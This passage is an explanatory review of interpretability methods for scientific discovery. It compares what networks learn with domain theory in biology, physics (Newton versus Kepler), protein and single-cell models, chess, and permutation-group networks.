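Researchers have run this kind of control in biology, with mixed results. *Sparsity is All You Need* compares networks based on real biological pathways with randomised versions. The randomised networks often performed as well or better across several measures and datasets, and both kinds of network ranked the importance of the inputs similarly. The study attributes most of the benefit of pathways to sparsity, because pathways reduce the number of links in the network.

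*DeePathNet* also compares real pathways with randomly altered ones. The real pathways gave better predictions of breast cancer subtypes, but made little difference for predicting cancer type or drug response. They did help when there was little data, which is when one would expect existing knowledge to be most valuable.

*Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology*, which uses known interactions between molecules, provides the clearest evidence that real knowledge helps. Networks with the real interactions performed 24% better on average than networks with randomised ones (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 40.1%). Even the randomised networks did better than an ordinary network and three other kinds of graph network, so part of the method's advantage over these came from its general design. The randomisation changed only the interactions, not the choice of molecules, so the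 control networks still contained some real knowledge.

These comparisons mostly concern accuracy, whereas the circularity objection is about explanations. Fortelny and Bock come closer to testing that objection. They found that networks with shuffled connections matched known biology about as well as the real networks until the weights were corrected for uneven connections. The shuffling also preserved some of the real structure, so it is hard to say how much of the match was built into the networks.

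The two Estonian studies compare networks with a theory to networks without one, so they can't separate the effect of the theory's content from the effect of the structure it adds. For the third-grade theory, a shuffled version would be an easy control to construct. For Responsible-DKT, reversing the rules so that two correct answers counted as a sign of poor mastery might not work, because training could give the reversed rule a negative weight and recover the original. A better control would trigger the rules with the pupil's answers on a different, randomly chosen skill.

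## Checking extracted structure against domain theory

Shuffling a theory shows how much of an explanation comes from what researchers built into the network. If nobody built the theory in, researchers can check more directly by extracting a structure from the trained network and comparing it with what the field already believes. The conclusion depends on whether the structure agrees with the theory and whether the network uses that structure.

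### Four possible results

| | The network uses the structure | The network does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with the theory | The network relies on a relationship that the theory describes | The hidden layers contain what the theory describes, but this does not explain the predictions |
| It disagrees with the theory | The network relies on something the theory lacks, which may be a flaw in the data or a discovery | Weak evidence about both the predictions and the theory |

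In the pupil network, H2 matches study habits exactly, but no prediction depends on it. If a theory of learning holds that pupils with good study habits pass more exams, someone who only compared H2 with the theory would wrongly conclude that the network supports the theory. The greyness kernel in the COVID-19 network probably belongs in the bottom right cell, since it has no medical meaning and the network's predictions hardly depend on it.

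A structure that agrees with the theory and that the network uses is the best case for the theory. How good it is depends on how likely the agreement would have been if the theory were wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{false})}$$

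Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being correct. If the extracted structure has a 90% chance of agreeing with the theory when the theory is correct and a 30% chance when it is wrong, finding agreement raises the theory's probability to 75%. If researchers built the theory into the network, those chances might be 95% and 90%, and agreement would raise the theory's probability only to 51%. Searching through thousands of hidden variables for a match also makes agreement likely when the theory is wrong.

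### The model and the world

Posner and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that "interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world". A simple example shows why we can't determine from the network alone whether what it has learned is true of the world.

Suppose that in one school every motivated pupil has a private tutor and no other pupil does. The data include motivation and marks, but not tutoring. Perhaps motivation raises marks, or perhaps only tutoring does. Both possibilities produce the same data, so the same training procedure produces the same network, in which switching a motivation unit changes the predicted mark. Probes, extracted rules and interventions on the network therefore can't show whether motivation itself raises marks.

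Outside evidence can. One could give tutors to some unmotivated pupils, or find a school where motivation and tutoring don't go together.

### Symbolic regression

Physics is a good place to test these ideas because its theories are exact and researchers can simulate data from a known law. Physicists usually write their theories as formulas rather than if-then rules. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, either measurements or quantities inside a network.

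The program starts with random formulas made from the available variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It keeps the ones that are short and fit well, changes or combines them at random, and repeats this many times. Longer formulas nearly always fit a little better, so the program also needs a way to decide when extra length is worthwhile. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, compared each formula with the next simpler one:

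$$\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta\, \text{complexity}}$$

Complexity depends on the number and type of operations, constants and variables. Suppose the best formulas with complexity 5, 7 and 12 have errors of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.009, respectively. The step from 5 to 7 scores 1.15 and the step from 7 to 12 only 0.02, so the program picks the formula with complexity 7.

One could run this search on the data directly, but the number of candidates soon becomes unmanageable. If a law consists of two unknown functions, one inside the other, and each has a billion candidates, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. If a neural network learns both functions first, the program can fit a formula to each separately and has only two billion candidates to consider.

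Cranmer and colleagues did this with a graph network trained on simulations of four or eight particles. One part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for every pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and another part uses the sum to predict the particle's acceleration. This has the same form as Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration. The training data did not include the forces.

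The researchers then checked how well a weighted sum of the true force's components reproduced the message numbers. The table gives the R² of the fit.

| Simulated force | 100 numbers per message | As many numbers as dimensions | 100 numbers, with a penalty on large values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (1/r²), two dimensions | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gravity (1/r²), three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
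| Springs, three dimensions | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Charged particles, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

The unrestricted messages showed almost no trace of the forces. This comparison used only the two or three numbers in each message that varied most, so the force could have been spread across the rest. Restricting the message to the right length made the forces visible in every case. The penalty did so for gravity and springs but not for charged particles.

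For gravity in three dimensions, symbolic regression turned one of the message numbers into

$$\text{message} \approx \frac{0.021\, m_2\, \Delta x - 0.077\, m_2\, \Delta y}{r^3}$$

where Δx and Δy are distances along two axes, r is the total distance and m₂ is the mass of the other particle. Dividing a distance by r³ gives the inverse-square law, since Δx/r³ is the same as (Δx/r)/r². The formula mixes two axes because the network is free to rotate its coordinates. The receiving particle's own mass is missing, which makes sense because it cancels when one calculates acceleration.

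The network found the form of the force, but the researchers had supplied a lot of physics. They assumed that particles interact in pairs, that one function describes every pair, and that the effects add together. They also gave the search program masses and distances as variables. Even with this help, the search did not always recover the law.

They then tried a problem with no known answer: predicting how much denser than average the region around a clump of dark matter is from the properties of nearby clumps. The data came from a simulation of the universe. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In another test, they left the densest fifth of the clumps out of the training data. The network was more accurate than the formula on the training data, but on the excluded clumps its error was 0.142, compared with 0.089 for the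 formula. This supports the formula as a description of the simulation, but testing whether it also describes the universe would require observations.

### Recovering Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) moved from simulated particles to 31 bodies in the solar system, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at half-hourly intervals and kept the next three years for validation. They also trained one number per body along with the network's weights.

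| Built in | Left for the method to find |
|---|---|
| Acceleration is force divided by the body's adjustable number (Newton's second law) | The adjustable numbers, which play the role of masses |
| The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) | How the force depends on the two masses |
| Only relative positions matter, and the forces on a body add up | How the force depends on distance |
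| Training examples in random orientations, to discourage a preferred direction | The gravitational constant |

After testing more than a hundred million formulas, the program gave its highest score to

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G\, M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

which is Newton's law of gravitation. This agreement is informative about the inverse-square form, which the network could have got wrong. It is no evidence for the third law, because the network could not have violated it.

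The data came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which supplies positions that astronomers calculate by fitting a model of gravity to observations. The rediscovery was therefore less independent of gravitational theory than it would have been with raw telescope measurements.

The learned masses show that calling a parameter "mass" doesn't make it accurate when the data don't determine its value. They were off by 9.1% on average, but the errors were much larger for bodies with little influence on the others. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so one can infer that mass only from the body's pull on something else. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so the data contained little information about their masses.

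Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. Even before this refit, the formula had predicted orbits better than the network, so in this case extracting the formula improved the model as well as describing it.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

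A network designed around forces will probably learn forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, July 2025) examines what a network learns without that design. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted each planet's next position from the earlier ones. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, which the network treated like words in a vocabulary.

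It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

Kepler could also predict orbits well, because he knew they were ellipses, but his laws didn't include forces. Newton's theory reduces a solar system to a state consisting of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. This state determines what happens next, as well as many other quantities, such as forces. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this theory should rely on the state when it learns a new task from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is how it generalises from limited data, so they call their test of this reliance an inductive bias probe.

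1. Choose a theory and the state that it uses.
2. Invent 100 small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For the orbits, each answer was a random weighted sum of the state's components, and each task had 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means continuing its training on those examples.
4. Have all 100 copies give answers for the same new stretches of orbit.
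5. Measure how similar the answers are for each pair of orbits.
6. Repeat this with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

The measure of similarity in step 5 is

$$I(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D=1}^{100}\bigl[m_D(x_i) - m_D(x_j)\bigr]^2$$

where m_D(x) is the answer for orbit x after fine-tuning on task D. If two orbits have almost the same state, every task should give them almost the same answer, and I should be close to zero. If their states differ a lot, some tasks should separate them.

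The network failed this test. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with similar ones. Results were also poor on an easier version, in which the copies had already received two correct answers from every test orbit.

This test measures whether the network uses the state when it learns something new, without examining activations as a linear probe does. Information that is decodable but unused therefore won't produce a good result. However, the test does not establish what the network uses to predict orbits, the task it was originally trained on.

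### The nonsensical laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict force. They gave it the correct direction and relative strength of the force for 1% of the positions of the eight planets in our solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the other positions. An oracle that averaged the forces from the two most similar known states predicted it well, so the examples contained enough information for a learner with access to the state.

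For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then drew five samples of its predictions, called "galaxies" in the study, and ran symbolic regression on each. Here are three of the results, with m₁ and m₂ as the masses and r as the distance:

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
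| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

In the formula for sample 2, gravity does not depend on distance. The search program was able to find Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

These formulas are not reliable descriptions of what the network calculates. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it finds even when none fits well, and small changes in the data can then produce a completely different one. The five samples came from one fine-tuned network. Vafa and colleagues write that it behaves "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim about how it works. But the results do establish that its predictions don't follow Newton's law.

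A fairer objection is that the network may have lacked information about the planets' masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the mass of a light planet has almost no effect on its own orbit, and the simulations left out the pull between planets. Lemos and colleagues had the same problem with Mercury and Venus.

Missing information about mass might explain some of the errors Vafa and colleagues found, but probably not all of them. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass. In the larger test, they gave the network the correct force at two moments in every test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

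### The same probe on a board game

If a network hasn't learned the theory, it must have learned something else that works. Vafa and colleagues found a plausible candidate in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks had kept the part of the state that their training task rewarded, which was the set of legal next moves. Their preferred next move was legal in more than 99% of cases. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, a network often got some of the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The probe also showed that the networks were worse at telling boards apart if the boards had the same legal moves.

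The study's tables do not support its claim that networks with better probe scores learn new tasks about the board more successfully. The correlations between score and accuracy on the three new tasks are printed without signs. Recalculating them gives the same sizes, but all three are negative (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The score here divides agreement on identical boards by agreement on different boards, and one untrained network with a score of about 23 strongly influences the result.

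Training on moves also lowered the transformer's ability to tell boards apart in the probe from 0.84 to 0.62, but raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%. It is therefore unclear how useful the probe is as a general measure of what a network has learned, though the force experiments don't depend on the probe.

### Kepler or Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. They identified three problems and a remedy for each.

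The first is the division of space into 7,000 intervals. Each interval starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from examples that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the original network with an R² of only 0.86, and circular orbits turned into fuzzy clouds. It is hard for a network to learn a law that depends on distances if it doesn't represent them accurately.

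One remedy is to use the coordinates themselves as inputs, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than using intervals. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until a planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network more robust. With the best settings for each approach, coordinates then gave more accurate predictions than intervals.

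The last change is to how many earlier positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one, because they determine where the planet is and how fast it is moving. Liu and colleagues trained networks that could use different numbers of earlier positions and probed them for forces and the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Positions visible to the network | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
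|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that a network given only a few earlier positions becomes Newtonian, while one given many becomes Keplerian, fitting an ellipse to those positions and extending it. The Keplerian networks also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, because using many positions makes them less sensitive to noise.

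Whether a network's extracted structure matches domain theory depends on which theory is chosen for the comparison. Kepler's ellipses are correct for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. A network that uses them gets those orbits right, but its structure doesn't match Newton's account of why planets move as they do.

The evidence for a Newtonian network is also weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For short time steps,

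$$\text{acceleration} \approx \frac{\text{next position} - 2 \times \text{current position} + \text{previous position}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

A linear probe can therefore read the acceleration vector from the activations of a network that predicts the next position well and still carries the last two positions. The probe could succeed even if the network never computes a force from the distance to the sun. This explanation doesn't cover the result for the force's magnitude, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. A more direct test would be to change the force represented inside the network and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

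Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes require someone to know what to look for. Their method can confirm that a network contains Newton's force, but it could not have revealed the force to someone who had never heard of it. They also speculate that Newtonian networks will cope better with situations unlike the training data.

Posner and colleagues take the original result as evidence that many networks don't contain the mechanisms scientists hope to extract, and they think training has to encourage such mechanisms from the start. The physics studies fit this view fairly well, since the force became visible when researchers shortened the messages or the network's view of the past. But each restriction is an assumption about how nature works, and somebody studying an unknown law would have to guess it.

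### Protein features that match known motifs

Biology has fewer exact laws, so researchers usually compare a network's features with databases of known functions. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 40,960 units on one such model, ESM2. They added a penalty that encourages neighbouring amino acids to activate the same units, since many functions depend on short stretches of the chain called motifs.

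They compared the units with 270 experimentally verified motifs. For each motif, they picked the unit that best distinguished amino acids inside the motif from those outside it. The median AUROC was 0.88, and the AUROC was above 0.9 for 114 motifs. An autoencoder without the extra penalty had a median AUROC of 0.80.

Choosing the best of 40,960 units will produce some good matches by chance, especially for motifs with few examples. Hou and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding motifs with fewer than 20 verified amino acids. *RumiFold* (2026) includes a more direct control for a different protein model. Its rule labelled 13.7% of the autoencoder's units, but only 1.1% for an untrained version.

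A unit can closely match a known concept and still be wrongly named after it. One unit in the study by Hou and colleagues matched 17 different motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. It predicted motifs at that end with a median AUROC of 0.97 but was useless for motifs elsewhere. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. The unit evidently responds to something these motifs share, so naming it after any one of them would be a mistake.

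Databases are also incomplete. As *RumiFold* notes, a missing annotation counts as a "no", even if the protein has the function but nobody has recorded it. So an apparent disagreement with biology may only reflect a gap in the database.

In a second experiment, Hou and colleagues went beyond known labels and looked for units related to stability, meaning how firmly part of a protein keeps its folded shape. They used laboratory measurements of how mutations affected the stability of 412 protein domains, which are parts that fold on their own. A program switched autoencoder units on or off until the model's predictions matched the measurements as closely as possible for 70% of the domains, and it kept 1,404 units.

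The researchers then tested this selection on the remaining domains, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the first group. The median rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.61, the same as on the domains used for the selection. On this dataset, the full set of units had scored 0.44 and the original model 0.43.

These measurements come from real proteins, so they are evidence from outside the model. They show that the 1,404 units together carry information about stability that applies to new domains, but not what any single unit does. Part of the improvement comes simply from using stability measurements, since the original model was trained only on sequences. Hou and colleagues also used the selected units to propose more stable proteins, but evaluated those designs only on a computer.

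*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features matched known stabilising factors, such as certain chemical bonds, and others pointed to individual amino acids that had not been characterised before. The study rightly calls these "candidate" stabilising residues, because confirming their effect would require replacing them in the laboratory and measuring the melting temperature.

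Agreement with biology doesn't show that a model uses the extracted structure either. *RumiFold* calls its labels descriptions, not causal tests, because nobody had removed or added the features. *From conservation scores to language models* makes the same point about attention. In one protein model, up to 63% of the strong attention links connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% expected by chance. Despite this match with known structure, the model may not rely on those links for its predictions.

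### Single-cell features that miss gene regulation

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested both agreement and use in Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. The study then compared the result with an experiment on real cells.

Many of the features corresponded to known biology. In Geneformer, 52.4% of more than 82,000 features matched at least one entry across five biological databases, as did 31.0% of about 24,500 features in scGPT. The matches included processes such as cell division and DNA repair.

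Kendiukhov then set 50 well-annotated Geneformer features to zero, one at a time, and measured how the model's output changed. For the median feature, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the feature's annotation as for other genes, and for one feature it changed 114.5 times as much. The model therefore uses these features. But part of the difference is expected, because a feature gets its annotation from the genes that activate it most, and removing it should affect those genes more.

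So far, the features belong in the most favourable cell of the table, because they agree with theory and the model uses them. They did much worse when tested against laboratory experiments. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. Researchers can turn down the gene for a transcription factor with a technique called CRISPRi and see how the cell responds. If the model had learned which genes each factor controls, features for those genes should respond specifically when the factor is turned down. They did so for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag two or three of 48 by chance.

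This is probably because genes can be active together without one controlling the other, just as motivation and tutoring went together in the imaginary school. A model can use such patterns to predict gene activity without learning which genes control which. The features describe real biological groupings, but a biologist who used them to infer control would be wrong most of the time.

Kendiukhov also retrained the autoencoders on cells from several tissues, in case the original cells had been too uniform, but the result rose only to 5 of 48. Kendiukhov concludes that the models limit the result. That is plausible, but the control changed only the cells, so a method other than a sparse autoencoder might still find some regulatory knowledge.

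### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess experts can test a concept that goes beyond existing theory by trying to learn it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed poorly represented in human games.

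Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

This suggests that the examples contain something even top players can learn. It is weaker evidence that the players learned the extracted concepts. The sample was only four people. Also, the solutions were AlphaZero's own moves, so the players may have become better at guessing its style in general. A comparison with players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could test this. To judge whether the concepts are good chess, one would also want to know whether they help players win games.

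### An extracted mechanism as a hypothesis

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a general procedure for such cases. They distinguish discoveries about the network (which information it represents, which of that information it uses, and what each component does) from discoveries about the field the data came from. A mechanism established in a network is only a source of hypotheses about that field, because the network may work differently from whatever generated its training data.

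Interpretability research can make such a hypothesis precise enough to be worth testing. Results could contradict a mechanism that specifies which pupils should improve, by how much, and what should stay the same, whereas almost any result is compatible with "motivation matters for mathematics". Hu and colleagues want researchers to test these predictions independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself. They suggest behavioural experiments, new datasets, interventions and measurements specific to the field.

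The promoter rules would suit this procedure. One of them favours a T at a certain position and excludes a C or G. Without using the network, a biologist could make one version of the DNA with a T there and another with a C or G, and measure how well RNA polymerase binds to each. If the enzyme bound equally well to both, the rule would be wrong about promoters, but it could still describe the network correctly.

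## When two explanations fit the same network

When a network doesn't match a theory of biology or learning, the theory may be incomplete. Mathematics offers cleaner tests, such as training small networks to compute the combined effect of two rearrangements of objects. Mathematicians have a complete theory of this task, and a computer can check every possible input. Yet two teams of researchers who studied the same kind of network described different algorithms.

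### Permutations, cosets and characters

A permutation is a rearrangement. Three objects X, Y and Z have six permutations. Composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Swapping places 2 and 3 turns X Y Z into X Z Y, and then swapping places 1 and 2 gives Z X Y. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives Y Z X, so the order matters.

The six permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. One member must leave any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member must have a member that undoes it. Combining three members in order must give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

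Sorting the six permutations by where they send X gives three sets of two, called cosets. Doing the same for Y and Z gives nine cosets in total, one for each pairing of an object with a place.

A representation assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For permutations of three objects, one representation uses 3×3 matrices of ones and zeros, where each entry shows whether a particular object goes to a particular place. A smaller one treats the objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation then rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it alone, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. The character of a permutation is the sum of the numbers on its matrix's main diagonal.

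| New order of X Y Z | Effect on the triangle | Objects that stay in place | Character of the 2×2 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Y Z | None | 3 | 2 |
| Y X Z, X Z Y or Z Y X | Reflection | 1 | 0 |
| Y Z X or Z X Y | Rotation by a third of a turn | 0 | −1 |

The number of objects that stay in place is always one more than the character. This number is the diagonal sum of the 3×3 matrix, which a change of coordinates splits into the 2×2 matrix and a single 1.

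### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to compose permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations and 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives a pair, a and b, and gives each of the 120 possible answers a score. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it works in three steps:

1. The incoming weights turn a and b into matrices.
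2. The hidden units multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined permutation.
3. For each possible answer c, the outgoing weights multiply this matrix by the one that undoes c and take the character.

If c is correct, undoing it puts every object back in its place. No permutation has a larger character than the one that changes nothing, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

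They supported this account with four kinds of evidence from one network:

- Two characters explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. One came from a representation with 4×4 matrices, the five-object version of the triangle. The other came from the sign representation, a single number that records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps.
- The same two representations accounted for practically all the variation in the incoming weights.
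- The researchers could calculate the 4×4 matrix of the combined permutation from the hidden activations almost perfectly.
- Removing this matrix from the activations raised the network's error from 0.000002 to 7.55, where random guessing gives about 4.8. Removing the parts that depended only on a or only on b made no difference.

Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the hidden units multiply 4×4 matrices, which is the central step of their algorithm.

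### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects and another 100 on permutations of six. Each network saw 40% of the pairs of permutations and learned to answer the rest correctly. The researchers noticed that the permutations contributed only a few distinct values to a hidden unit, and that permutations in the same coset of some subgroup (a smaller group within the group) contributed nearly the same value.

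Three objects are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a unit has to test whether the combined permutation sends X to place 3. The permutation carried out first moves X to some place, and the other one moves the contents of some place to place 3. The answer is yes if these are the same place. The unit can compare them by adding two numbers:

| Place | Added if the first permutation sends X there | Added if the second permutation moves that place's contents to place 3 |
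|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |

The sum is zero only if the places match. A rectified linear unit responds only to positive sums, so it doesn't respond to half the mismatches, but another unit with all signs reversed does. If either unit is active, the combined permutation can't send X to place 3, and the outgoing weights lower the scores of the two answers that send it there.

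The network needs nine such tests, one for each coset. A wrong answer then loses points for every object that it sends to the wrong place. If each mistake costs one point, an answer's score is the number of objects it sends to the correct place, minus 3. In this sense the network counts the cosets that an answer shares with the correct one. (In the table some mismatches cost two points, but extra units with different values can even this out.)

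More than 99% of the hidden units showed some concentration on cosets, most of them almost perfectly. Removing those that didn't left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways that should break the algorithm or leave it intact:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
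| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Make units respond equally to positive and negative sums | 100%, with a smaller error than before |

The coset account predicts all four results. For example, a unit that responds to sums of either sign detects every mismatch, so the error should fall. The matrix account gives no reason to expect the error to fall.

Stander and colleagues also looked for the matrix multiplication. They found no evidence of it except in the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s.

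### Evidence that fits both accounts

Suppose the correct answer for three objects is Z X Y. The two accounts give the six possible answers these scores:

| Possible answer | Matrix account (character) | Coset account (objects in the correct place) |
|---|---|---|
| Z X Y | 2 | 3 |
| X Z Y, Z Y X or Y X Z | 0 | 1 |
| X Y Z or Y Z X | −1 | 0 |

Each count is always exactly one more than the corresponding character. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities the network calculates from them, so both columns give the correct answer a probability of 66%. Trained networks are far more confident because their scores are further apart. The difference is also one with five objects, where the characters are 4, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the counts are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The match between characters and output scores therefore supports the coset account just as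 well.

Some of the evidence from inside the network is also ambiguous. The nine entries of the 3×3 matrix are the answers to the nine coset tests, and each entry of the 2×2 matrix is a weighted sum of them. Anyone with the test results could therefore calculate the matrix of the combined permutation, even if no unit had multiplied matrices. Deleting that information would break either algorithm. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at how individual units combine their inputs.

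### An account that combines the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did this and found a structure that both teams had missed. The triangle is again the simplest example. If its corners are at heights of 0.87, 0 and −0.87, a unit can measure the height of one corner after a permutation has moved it. This height is a weighted sum of the entries in the 2×2 matrix, as the matrix account requires, and it is the same for all permutations that send the corner to the same place, as the coset account requires. Apart from scale, the three heights are the values 1, 0 and −1 from the coset test.

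For five objects, five evenly spaced directions in four-dimensional space replace the corners. A complete set needs units for all 25 ordered pairs of these directions, and all the units must measure "height" along the same line. The output then depends only on how a possible answer differs from the correct one, so the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs.

Neither of the earlier accounts implies the other. A unit with values 1, 0 and 0 would respond to cosets, but its average isn't zero, so it would mix two representations. The coset account doesn't explain why trained units avoid this, as Stander and colleagues acknowledge. Conversely, a unit that follows a point away from the triangle's symmetry axes can have a different value for each of the six permutations. Such a unit would fit the matrix account but not the coset account.

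The combined account also explains why networks learn one 4×4 representation much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues showed that the common one needs only five directions, and so at least 25 units, while the rarer one needs ten directions and 100 units.

The later paper *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the structure mathematically. It proves that when hidden units square their input and the network trains on every pair, each unit almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (one that can't be split into smaller ones), along with its complex conjugate. The unit's weights also take a simple form called rank one. With real numbers, such a unit measures one vector along one line.

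In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use weights of the same form in their construction and call this essentially equivalent to the main claim by Wu and colleagues. But rank one produces cosets only if the vector also belongs to a small set that the permutations only rearrange, such as the triangle's corners. The proof by He and colleagues therefore explains the matrix part of the combined account better than the coset part.

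### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy. For the permutation networks, it has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network.
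3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right about all of them.

If the correct answer leads by 10 points and the difference is at most 4, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 12, the network could be right or wrong. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee useless, but it can't make it false.

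Running all 14,400 pairs through the network would also measure accuracy, but the proof gives a guarantee with less work, which is possible only if the explanation captures a real regularity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

Across 100 networks trained on five objects, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The combined account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a guarantee lacked some of the 25 pairs or measured height along different lines. All 100 networks had the patterns that Chughtai and Stander reported, so one can find both patterns in a network without understanding how it gets its answers.

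The coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network. This doesn't refute it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Their other check is more damaging to the account. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and the results pointed in the same direction. The original interventions were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

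Larger networks will be harder to handle this way. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the parts nobody understands look like noise, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way.

### Counting the explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and decides whether exactly one of two inputs is "yes". A network could calculate this as "at least one, but not both" or as "only the first, or only the second".

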